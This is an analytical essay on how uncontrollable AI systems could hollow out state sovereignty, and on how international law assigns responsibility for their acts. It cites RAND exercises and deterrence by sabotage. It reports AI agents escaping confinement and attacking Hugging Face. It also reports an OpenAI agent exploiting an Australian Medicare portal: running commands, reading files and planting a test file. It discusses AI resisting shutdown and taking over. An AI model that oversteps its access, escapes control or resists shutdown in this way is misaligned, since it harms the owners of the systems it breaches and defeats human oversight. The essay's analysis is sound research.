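A state's independence and recognition depend mainly on who has the right to decide, while control of its borders depends entirely on what officials can do. Domestic sovereignty requires both the right and the ability to decide. Machine power takes away the ability but may leave the right untouched, so a state could lose control of its borders and its administration while keeping its independence and recognition on paper.

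### Force

Weber thought rulers need the material means of ruling, such as weapons, and staff who obey them. Staff obey partly because they accept the ruler's right to command and partly because they want pay and honour. He considered the fear of losing these rewards the final basis of their loyalty. An air defence system receives no pay or honour, so a government cannot keep it obedient by threatening to take them away. The government relies instead on having trained the system well, and on being able to retrain it or switch it off.

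Suppose a state owns 200 interceptor missiles and the software that decides when to fire them. It signs a ceasefire, but the general staff cannot make the software apply the new rules. No gang or rebel army in the country has comparable weapons, so the state still has a monopoly of force against everyone else. But that monopoly is of little use to the government, because it can neither use the force nor hold it back.

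Hobbes would have considered this fatal. He argued that commanding the army is enough to make someone sovereign, and that a ruler who gives up the army gains nothing by keeping the courts, because nobody will enforce their judgments. He also thought an army was useless to a ruler who could not raise money, so by his reasoning a state could lose the use of its army by losing control of taxation.

Later history gives little support to the claim that a state that loses one of these powers loses them all. Krasner observes that no country has ever had the system of authority Hobbes wanted, and that highly centralised states have not been especially stable. A state that lost control of one missile battery would still have the rest of its forces. Hobbes's warning applies only if those forces could not overcome the lost battery.

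### Administration and law

Hobbes compared civil laws to chains that run from the sovereign's lips to the subjects' ears. If software calculates every pension, the chain has to pass through it. Suppose parliament votes to raise pensions for widows and the system goes on paying the old rate. The new law is valid and any judge would uphold it, but no widow gets the increase. A court can order the state to pay one of them what she is owed, but the system will underpay her again the next month.

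Human officials can obstruct a law too. Weber believed an official should object to an order he thought wrong but, if his superior insisted, carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed. Without this discipline, he warned, the whole apparatus would fall to pieces. Ministers can dismiss an official who breaks this discipline, but they lose that remedy if they cannot retrain or replace the software.

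Krasner says that well-ordered states have both legitimate and effective authorities, and failed states have neither. Machine power would leave the legitimate authorities in place, but the government would lose its ability to change what was happening. The country might still be very well run, with salaries paid on time and police answering calls. A researcher checking for signs of a failing state, such as unpaid soldiers and lawless districts, would find nothing wrong.

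### Control of borders

Governments have long worried about what crosses their borders, and that now includes data. Yew and colleagues trace the term "internet sovereignty" to a 2010 Chinese government white paper. They also mention that South Korea's data protection authority investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for sending users' data abroad without the required safeguards.

AI could strengthen a state's interdependence sovereignty, which is its control over what crosses its borders, if the state kept control of the software. Customs officers can open only a small fraction of the containers that pass through a large port, but software could check the papers and scans for all of them. If machines controlled the software instead, the border might be tighter than ever, but the government would have no say over it. If the harvest failed and ministers wanted to admit grain that the system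 classed as a disease risk, they would be unable to let it in.

### Freedom from outside direction

Some governments already see foreign AI as a threat to their independence. According to Yew and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as claimed by both Japan and South Korea, and this conflict with the South Korean government's position prompted efforts to build Korean models. Such an answer does not give OpenAI or Japan any authority in South Korea, though the worry is understandable.

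Machine power over a state's own system is a stranger problem because it need not involve any foreigner. Krasner writes that a country keeps its Westphalian sovereignty as long as no external actor tries to influence its domestic authorities. Somalia in the late 1990s could meet this condition even though its government had collapsed. A state under machine power would meet it too, unless we count the system as an external actor. The state owns the system, it runs on the state's territory, and ministers installed it lawfully. But nobody in the country can direct it, just as they could not direct a foreign governor.

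Krasner lists four ways states lose autonomy. Rulers may sign a convention, such as a human rights accord, that exposes them to outside scrutiny. They may agree to a contract that binds them as long as the other side keeps its part, they may give in to threats, or a stronger state may impose its wishes. All four involve another ruler. A government that bought a useful system and later found it could not change the system would have signed a contract with the seller, but it would never have agreed to let anyone else govern. The state would still be independent if independence only means freedom from other states, but not if it means that a people governs itself.

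### Recognition

Recognition would probably survive longest, because it has never depended much on whether a government controls anything. Krasner's *Recognition Organized Hypocrisy Once Again* (2013) estimates that between a quarter and a third of generally recognised states lack either effective government or autonomy. Former colonial powers recognised weak new states quickly because they wanted governments they could make agreements with. Somaliland, by contrast, had effective government in 2013, but no other state recognised it.

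Recognition brings benefits, including prestige for leaders, easier agreements and access to foreign aid. A state under machine power could keep all of these for years, but it would have trouble keeping a treaty that required the system to behave differently. Its president could promise to halve the number of patrols along a disputed river, for instance, but the system would control how many were sent. After one or two broken promises, other governments might still recognise the state but stop relying on its signature.

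### A state with a flag and no decisions

A country could keep its flag, its UN seat and its legal ownership of the AI system that runs its army, taxes and borders. It could still hold free elections and receive foreign ambassadors, even if nobody in the country or anywhere else could change any decision the system makes.

The following table compares this country with a failed state and a protectorate. In Krasner's account, a major power controls a protectorate's foreign policy but not its domestic policy.

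| Part of sovereignty | Failed state | Protectorate | State under machine power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Little authority or control | Largely kept | Authority kept, control lost |
| Interdependence | Little control of borders | Varies | Borders may be tight, but the government has no say |
| Westphalian | Kept if outsiders stay away | Lost in foreign policy | Kept only in the sense that no foreign state rules |
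| International legal | Usually kept | Often limited | Kept |

Hobbes gives two answers to whether the country is still sovereign. He held that a ruler who grants away powers without expressly renouncing sovereignty has granted nothing, since the powers are inseparable from the office. By that rule, parliament is still sovereign and may rightfully take everything back. But he also thought that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. People look for protection in their own sword or "in anothers", he wrote, and obey whoever provides it. These citizens get their protection from a system that parliament cannot direct, so by this second rule they may no longer owe parliament obedience. Hobbes could not have called the system sovereign either, because he thought only a man or an assembly could be sovereign.

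Weber's definition gives a clearer answer. The government claims a monopoly of force, but the claim fails because the government cannot decide how that force is used. On this view, the country still appears on maps but is no longer a state in the full sense.

The limit in the thought experiment would hold even if every citizen wanted to remove it. This makes it different from the unchangeable decisions that sovereign states already live with, which last because people continue to uphold them. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish human dignity or democracy, and few people think this makes Germany less sovereign. But Germans wrote that rule, German judges interpret it, and the German people could adopt a new constitution.

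This country seems to be sovereign in law but not in fact. Its legal sovereignty would still be worth something. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, but the United States never recognised the annexation, and Baltic diplomats kept their legations in Washington open for half a century. When Soviet power collapsed in 1991, the three states could restore their independence instead of having to argue for it from nothing. A people that regained the ability to overrule its machines would likewise benefit from having kept its parliament and courts, though these institutions would not help it regain that ability.

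A protectorate looks similar from outside. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 but did not declare a protectorate until 1914. The khedive, Egypt's ruler, kept his palace and ministers, and the country still legally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. But in 1884 the British government made clear that ministers who would not follow its advice would lose their posts.

Egyptians under British occupation knew who was in charge. They could petition the British consul-general, write to London newspapers, go on strike and make the occupation expensive. After a mass uprising in 1919, Britain ended the protectorate in 1922, though it kept troops and considerable influence in the country. People could always have reversed British control, even if for years only people in London could do so. The citizens in the thought experiment have nobody to persuade or wear down. They have lost more control than the Egyptians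 did, though their country may be richer and safer than Egypt was and they may feel less humiliated.

### The slave soldiers who took Egypt

Weber described rulers who distrusted their nobles and relied instead on slaves and household servants. They equipped armies from their own granaries and armouries, and Weber thought these dependents were completely chained to the ruler, with no competing power of their own. An AI system that a state owns outright seems to be an even better servant of this type, but in thirteenth-century Egypt, soldiers who owed everything to their master took over his state.

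Al-Salih Ayyub, a member of Saladin's dynasty, became sultan of Egypt in 1240. Relatives and free-born troops had deserted him during his rise to power, so he bought large numbers of boys, most of them Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. His officers converted them to Islam and trained them as cavalry. The Arabic word for such a soldier, *mamluk*, means someone who is owned. They had no family in Egypt and no other patron, and they became his best troops.

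In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt. The sultan died that November, and his widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death while his commanders continued the war. The Mamluks drove back the French at Mansura in February 1250, and the Egyptians captured Louis in April. By then the sultan's son, Turanshah, had arrived to take the throne. He began giving important posts to his own followers, and in May a group of his father's Mamluks killed him. Shajar al-Durr ruled for about three months and then married Aybak, a Mamluk commander, who became sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

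The comparison with AI holds best for the order of events. The sultan acquired the Mamluks because they were loyal only to him, and a president might prefer drones to conscripts for the same reason. By the time of the French invasion, the dynasty could not survive without the Mamluks. When the new ruler tried to replace them, they moved against him. People who fear an AI takeover expect a system to resist in a similar way if its owner tries to switch it off.

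The old titles also outlasted the old rulers. For several years Aybak had a child from Saladin's family as his nominal co-sultan. Later Mamluk sultans kept a caliph in Cairo who gave their rule religious approval but had almost no power. Biographers say that during al-Salih's reign the jurist Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam ruled that several powerful commanders had never been properly freed and still belonged to the treasury. He insisted on selling them at auction. In the story, which may be embellished, he succeeds only because the commanders, who are armed, eventually accept his ruling against them.

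The comparison fails in other respects. Masters normally freed their Mamluks at the end of training, so most of the soldiers who killed Turanshah were probably not slaves at the time. They had been loyal to his father, al-Salih, out of gratitude and self-interest, and that loyalty did not transfer to Turanshah when he inherited the throne. They also wanted rank, income and safety, as people commonly do, but whether AI systems will have goals that lead them to seek power is still in dispute. Al-Salih could not read his soldiers' thoughts or retrain them overnight, whereas the owner of a model can at least inspect its reasoning and adjust its weights.

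Other differences made the Mamluks less dangerous than a hostile AI system might be. They could not copy themselves. Their sons did not usually inherit their position, so the regime had to keep buying boys from abroad, much as today's AI depends on new chips. They also grew old, quarrelled and needed farmers to feed them. The coup moved power from one group of people to another, so Egyptians could bargain with their new rulers as they had with the old ones.

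One dramatic case is also weak evidence of how often slave armies turned on their owners. The Ottoman sultans relied for centuries on the janissaries, an infantry corps that began with enslaved boys. The janissaries deposed several sultans and murdered Osman II in 1622, but the same dynasty stayed on the throne. In 1826 Mahmud II was able to destroy the corps and recover control because he had built up other troops and won over the artillery.

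### States that own, rent or have neither

Most governments rent much of the AI they use. Barrett-Taylor and Ford describe how this works in the military in *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of “War as a Service”* (2025). A defence ministry that once specified, bought and owned its weapons may now subscribe to a command platform that relies on one company's cloud and another's model, each with its own contract. An expired licence or a failed server could disable the platform, and its data may pass through several countries.

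Barrett-Taylor and Ford conclude that a state's claim to exclusive authority over violence becomes conditional. They overstate how far this has gone when they say defence ministries no longer own their data environments, since many still run their own classified networks. But they identify a real difference from older military contracting. A government can dismiss a company of mercenaries, but a cloud provider is harder to dismiss if the government relies on it for both tax collection and targeting.

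A state that rents a system loses control first to the owner. It may also be subject to the laws of the owner's home country, but it can still negotiate, pay more or look for another supplier. Renting offers no protection if the owner loses control too. Suppose 20 governments run their border checks on one company's model, and its engineers find they can no longer correct it. All 20 would have the same problem at once, and none would have the weights or the staff to work on it.

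Owning the system removes the foreign supplier's veto, at least for the parts the state really owns, but it also leaves the state with no supplier to turn to when something goes wrong. A state with its own engineers and data centres is in the best position to keep control, but the more of its administration it moves onto the system, the more it stands to lose if those engineers or data centres fail. A state that owned the system without having the engineers would lack both outside help and the expertise to keep control itself.

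States with neither would keep much of their domestic sovereignty for longer, because clerks would still do the work, but they would be more exposed abroad. A neighbour's automated customs system could still reject exports from a country that keeps its tax records on paper, or officers across the border might be unable to order their own drones to stand down.

They also have little say in the rules. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a United Nations report which found that the seven rich countries of the G7 belonged to every prominent international AI governance effort it examined, while more than 100 countries belonged to none. Chesterman adds that many developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing its benefits. Some small states have begun to work together. Yew and colleagues describe an *AI Playbook for Small States* that Singapore and Rwanda developed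 to help a forum of 108 countries pool demand and talent. Pooling could improve these countries' bargaining position as customers, but it would not give them control over any model they buy access to.

### RAND's account of the danger to states

The US research organisation RAND treats these questions as matters of national security. Jim Mitre, who runs its work on global and emerging risks, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the government should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, set out five problems:

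1. A "wonder weapon" might appear suddenly, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate.
2. A systemic shift might change the balance of power between states.
3. AGI might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
4. Artificial entities might act with enough agency to count as independent actors on the world stage.
5. The race to build AGI might itself cause instability, or even a war.

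Mitre argues that in systemic shifts, states that adopt a technology widely tend to gain more than the state that invents it. For example, AGI might favour armies that hide over armies that search, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. States that adapted well could greatly expand their influence.

His artificial entity is a system that escapes its confinement, operates across the internet and makes decisions with far-reaching consequences. In the extreme case, it resists attempts to turn it off. Such a system was hypothetical when he spoke. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped their confinement and attacked another company, though they had no lasting independence.

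These two problems push a state towards conflicting policies. To benefit from a systemic shift, it has to adopt AI quickly and throughout its armed forces, which puts more of those forces within reach of any system that slips out of control. A state could become the strongest in its region while its own government decided less and less of what its forces did. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a short account of Mitre's work, reports his warning that progress on one problem could unintentionally make another worse.

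RAND's list is a set of possibilities, and Mitre gave the senators no estimate of how likely any of them was. The list also leaves out cases like the pension system that nobody can correct. An artificial entity has agency and pursues its own objectives, but the pension system may have none. A defence ministry that planned only for these five problems would watch for a machine that rebelled and might miss one that nobody could change.

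### Whether firms are the real rivals

Many scholars think the focus on machines overlooks the companies that own them. Chesterman argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between China and the West or between rich and poor countries. University researchers, often with public money, began the work behind today's language models, but by 2022 companies were releasing nearly all the significant new models. Outside the European Union, governments have hesitated to pass new laws for fear of driving the industry away, and company lawyers have outmatched those who try to apply existing laws.

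He compares the largest technology companies to the East India Company, which he says controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. He accepts that today's companies have less economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

The comparison also shows that a state can bring such a rival under control. The East India Company depended on a charter from the British state, and Parliament gradually tightened its supervision. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year Parliament transferred the company's territories to the Crown. Washington's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that a powerful government can still discipline an AI company, though a small country that rents AI from the same company has no comparable power over it.

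Srivastava and Bullock doubt that companies will replace states. They expect the two to both cooperate and compete, as governments seek sovereignty over AI by regulating it and sovereignty through AI by building their own abilities with the companies' help. European law already does some of both. Chesterman also acknowledges that some authoritarian governments use technology companies to strengthen their own power. This mixed picture fits the evidence better than the claim that states are retreating everywhere.

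For most governments today, companies are the more immediate rivals, because they hold the weights and employ the people who can change them. That remains true only while those people can still change the weights. If a company lost control of a system on which a country depended, the government could nationalise the company and take over its data centres, its staff and the legal title to the system, but it would still be unable to change the system.

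## When an owned system acts on its own: responsibility and the reaction of other states

If a government nationalised a company because nobody could correct the company's AI system, the government would own that system. If the system then shut down a hospital in another country, that country would want compensation, and possibly revenge. Under international law, a state is not responsible for damage merely because it owns what caused it, but losing control of what it owns does not excuse the state either.

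### When a state answers for what others do

The main rules are in a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them, and lawyers regard most of them as binding custom. A state commits a wrongful act if some conduct is attributable to it and that conduct breaches one of its international obligations. States have several obligations that an attack on a hospital could breach. The Geneva Conventions protect hospitals in wartime, and in peacetime most governments would call such an attack a violation of sovereignty. Attribution is often harder to establish, and it depends mainly on four of the articles:

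- The conduct of a state's organs, such as its ministries, courts and armed forces, is the state's own conduct (Article 4).
- So is the conduct of a private body that the law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a company that runs a prison, while it acts in that role (Article 5).
- Both remain the state's conduct if the organ or company exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it was acting in its official capacity (Article 7).
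- The conduct of private people is the state's if they were in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8).

Judges have usually interpreted direction and control narrowly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not attribute the contras' crimes to the United States, because the United States had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control", but the ICJ declined to adopt it in 2007.

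A state also has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. This duty, known as due diligence, requires reasonable effort rather than a particular result. What is reasonable depends on what the state knew or should have known and what it could have done.

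### An army's agent that disobeys

Suppose an army sends an AI agent into a neighbour's networks to track troop trains and orders it to leave medical facilities alone. The agent takes over a hospital's servers because they make a convenient relay, and the hospital's systems fail.

The army's state would almost certainly be responsible. The agent is not an organ of the state, but the unit that runs it is. Under Article 7, the order to spare hospitals would not remove the state's responsibility. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who had shot a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, after he refused to give them money. Nobody had ordered the killing, but the officers had used their rank and the means the army had given them. The agent likewise used access and computing power from the army.

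A state that lost control of its agent altogether might plead force majeure. The articles excuse a breach that results from an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to comply, unless the state brought about the situation or accepted the risk of it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a government that released an agent into foreign networks could hardly call the agent's misbehaviour unforeseen.

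Losing control would worsen the state's legal position. A state responsible for a continuing breach has to end it and repair the damage. If its engineers cannot recall the agent, the breach continues and the compensation it owes grows. Meanwhile, the victim state may take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, to press the responsible state to end a breach it can no longer stop.

A state is not normally responsible for the acts of rebels who have escaped its authority, and its lawyer could compare the agent to a rebel army. The comparison is poor on the day of the attack, when the agent is still using the army's machines and passwords, but it would be better for a system that had copied itself to other people's computers and pursued its own goals for years. No international court has decided such a case.

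States already accept responsibility for space objects they no longer control. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, Cosmos 954, fell out of control and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. No comparable treaty covers AI systems.

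### A company's agent

If the agent belonged to a private company that ran it from a data centre in the same state, its acts probably could not be attributed to that state. The company is not an organ of the state, the law has not empowered it to govern anything, and no official told it to enter the hospital's network. According to the Commission's commentary on the articles, even owning every share in the company would not by itself make the state responsible. A state whose army had only rented the company's model would be responsible for what the army's copy did, because legal title matters less than who was using the system and in what capacity.

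The state would still have its duty of due diligence. It would breach that duty if the company told the government on Monday that its agents were running out of control in foreign hospitals' computer systems, and by Friday the government had done nothing, although it could have cut the data centre's power. The state would probably not be in breach if the government had tried everything available and failed.

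A state that can no longer switch off the systems on its territory may therefore owe its neighbours less than one that can. The hospital's government would reply that the state should never have given up that power. But the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the best-known study of how international law applies to cyber operations, rejects a general duty to take precautions against attacks that nobody has yet planned. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands say it does, while Britain and Israel have doubted that a specific rule exists.

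A government can also take on responsibility by endorsing private people's actions, as Iran did after students occupied the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. If a company's AI agent happened to cripple an enemy's command network, ministers who celebrated in public could make their government responsible for the attack.

### A stolen copy

If a foreign intelligence service stole the model's weights and its officers used the copy against the hospital, their state would be responsible, just as if they had used any other tool. If the thieves were criminals, the country they operated from would have the duty of due diligence. The original owner would still own the model, but neither it nor anyone acting for it would have acted against the hospital.

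In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. It spread using a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and that hackers had stolen and published. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea for the attack. Microsoft's president criticised intelligence agencies for stockpiling such tools, but no government is known to have brought a legal claim against the United States for losing this one.

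A stolen AI agent might create a larger gap in responsibility, because it could keep attacking after both its owner and the thieves had lost control of it. The only state with a duty to act might then be one that happened to have the infected computers on its territory.

### Whether a machine's act is anyone's conduct

According to the Commission's commentary, an act of a state must involve an act or omission by human beings. Most lawyers think the use of an AI system meets this requirement. They regard the system as equipment and its operation as the conduct of the officers who deploy it, just as firing a missile is their conduct even if the missile goes off course. Bérénice Boutin (2023), a scholar of international law, adds that a state can be responsible even before deployment, for developing or buying a military system without making sure that it can comply with the law.

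Other scholars think this leaves a gap. The law of war forbids directing an attack at a hospital, but perhaps nobody directed this one and the officers took reasonable care. The attack could then be attributable to the state without breaching the law. Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2016) that autonomous weapons can cause serious violations that nobody intended, and that states should have to pay for them regardless of fault.

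An older dispute of the same kind concerns honest mistakes. In 1988 the crew of a US warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States eventually agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families but never accepted legal responsibility. A state whose military agent attacked a hospital would probably argue the same way, admitting that the agent was its own but denying that the accident broke any rule. The argument would be strongest if the state's engineers had tested the agent carefully and weakest if they had seen earlier versions do the same thing.

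### The intrusion into an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, possibly the first known case of its kind, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

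The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Its task, as part of a test, was to research medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

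OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. McGuirk (2026) reports in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* that the information the agent took is now public.

Australia learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened. OpenAI discovered it after 54 days, on 11 August according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. The company told no one in Australia for another 30 days, which it said it spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September it notified Australia by emailing an inbox that the public uses to report security flaws.

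The Australian side was slow too. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare found the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard the news nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The agency's own systems had not detected the intrusion in June.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach on 24 September and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern". On 6 October a parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned the company in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response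 to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* says the company had since reported another intrusion, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

Kwon also described the June breach as "not super sophisticated". He probably meant to reassure people, but it means that for weeks neither the victim nor the attacker's owner noticed a fairly simple attack on a national government.

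On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised an AI safety regulator, though it has not released the full review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It plans to introduce legislation in 2027. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report AI breaches.

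The company itself may face no penalty. McGuirk reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Australia would also have had a weak claim against the United States. OpenAI is not an organ of the US government, and there is no sign that officials directed the agent or knew about it, since the company did not know until August. Albanese called the direct implications "minor", so even governments that accept a duty of due diligence in cyberspace might think the harm too small for that duty to apply. If a US intelligence agency had been running the agent, its commands on the server would have been an act of the United States.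 Australia might not have been able to tell from the server's records alone whether a company or an agency was running it.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

A government that knows it is under attack but not who is attacking has a harder problem than Australia did. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that put people in that position. The exercises took place over two months from spring 2025, and each lasted two hours and required no preparation from participants. They played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

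Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seven were current or former principals (the most senior decision-makers), ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only the last group to take part was made up entirely of people with government experience.

The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future and had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later. Participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew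 their goals.

In the first turn, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI could spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation against a rogue AI.

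Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Participants in all four sessions also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they thought the government had a poor ability to do this. They did not know which machines were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. It would need the help of many companies, some of them foreign. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into such machines, since an intruder might disable a software switch. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights.

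They were no better prepared to fight the AI itself. In the second turn, they suggested measures ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which burn out electronics over a wide area. In two sessions, they discussed whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines, but did not agree. All four groups thought a back channel to China would help and should be set up before a crisis.

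A role-play is good for revealing what people would want to know and which plans do not exist. The finding that the responses conflict is also fairly secure, because it follows from the responses themselves, not the number of participants. Participants' low opinion of the government's ability to shut a system down is weaker evidence, because although seventeen of them had worked in government and might know, nobody tried to shut anything down.

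The exercises cannot show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote it into the script, or how an AI would behave, because no AI took part. The script also made attribution the central problem by withholding the source of the attack for one turn and then supplying it with certainty. A real president might wait months for an attribution and get only a probability. All the players advised the American side, so the exercises also cannot show whether Beijing would respond through the back channel or believe what it heard.

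### Whether the owner of the best system is stronger

The usual argument for racing to build advanced AI is that it will give its owner a large economic and military advantage, and that rivals will build it anyway, so a country is better off owning it than being at the mercy of one that does. But the owner gets this advantage only if it controls the AI, and racing leaves less time to ensure that control.

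A hypothetical example shows how much depends on control. Two states are trying to build the same system. A system under control is worth 10 to its owner and 2 to the loser, and if nobody controls the system, both get nothing. A careful developer has a 90% chance of keeping control and a hasty one has a 60% chance. If both go at the same speed, each is equally likely to finish first, but if only one of them races, it certainly wins. A state can then expect the following:

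| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| State races | 6 | 3.6 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 3.6, although each would get 5.4 if both were careful. Trust does not help, because a state that knew its rival would be careful would still do better by racing.

If the hasty developer has only a 50% chance of keeping control, racing against a careful rival is worth 5, less than the 5.4 from being careful too. Each state then prefers to be careful if it believes the other will be, although it would still race against a rival that raced. If the chance is below about 54%, trust and inspection could therefore solve the problem. The numbers are invented, but in general, governments that seriously doubted they could control advanced AI would have a selfish reason to restrain themselves together.

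Inspection may do harm, though. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which each team can neglect safety to go faster. They found that disaster became more likely in the model when there were more teams, when the teams were more hostile to one another, and when they knew more about one another's progress. A team that learns its rival is just ahead may cut corners to catch up. However, the teams in the model cannot make agreements, which are the main reason for states to want inspections.

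A state might also gain something from a system it only partly controls. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described threats that leave something to chance, in which one side frightens the other by creating a danger that neither fully controls. A state with unpredictable drones might win concessions that it would not win with reliable ones. But a neighbour has a reason to give way only if doing so ends the danger. A government that cannot call off its drones cannot offer that, and the neighbour's best option may be to destroy them.

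A state with the most capable system in the world could still be weaker than a rival whose inferior system does what its government wants. This applies most clearly when the state has lost control of its system completely. But governments have always relied on soldiers who sometimes disobeyed, and a system that misbehaved once in 10,000 missions might still be a great advantage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

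*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that the great powers would not let a rival reach superintelligence first. A state that got there and kept control could dominate the others, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Its rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and fear of sabotage should stop any state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

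The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that degraded a training run. If those failed, a rival could attack more openly and eventually bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this threat already exists and want to make it more stable. They suggest that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let one another verify what their AI projects are doing.

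The threat works only if a rival can tell what a state is building. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but they can't detect an advance in software. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called this an observability problem. Defenders of the proposal can answer that the largest training runs need enormous data centres and hundreds of staff, some of whom a foreign service could recruit. That might reveal the project, but not how close it was to success. OpenAI took 54 days to learn what one of its own agents had done in Australia, and a foreign spy would usually know less than the owner.

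States would also have to agree on what they were forbidding. A nuclear attack is a single event, whereas AI improves step by step, and a state could keep each step too small to justify a war. One possible line is the point at which AI systems do AI research by themselves. But AI can take over that work bit by bit, as Anthropic's estimates for its own research suggest, and it is hard to say what share should trigger an attack. Vague threats sometimes work, since a cautious government will stay well short of a line it cannot locate, but a less cautious one may cross it by accident.

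Sabotage has delayed programmes more often than it has ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran built more. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger and more secret weapons programme. An AI developer that expected sabotage could hide its data centres, spread copies of its model's weights or try to finish sooner. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage can fairly reply that deterrence succeeds when no attack is necessary, and that a delay of a year or two could be enough to negotiate an agreement.

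Preventive sabotage would also be hard to justify legally. Countermeasures must respond to an earlier wrongful act and cannot involve force, and training a powerful model is not in itself wrongful. A state could plead necessity, but only if it faced a grave and imminent peril and had no other way to prevent it. If its hackers shut down a data centre that also served hospitals, the state would be responsible for the results in the same way as the army in the earlier example.

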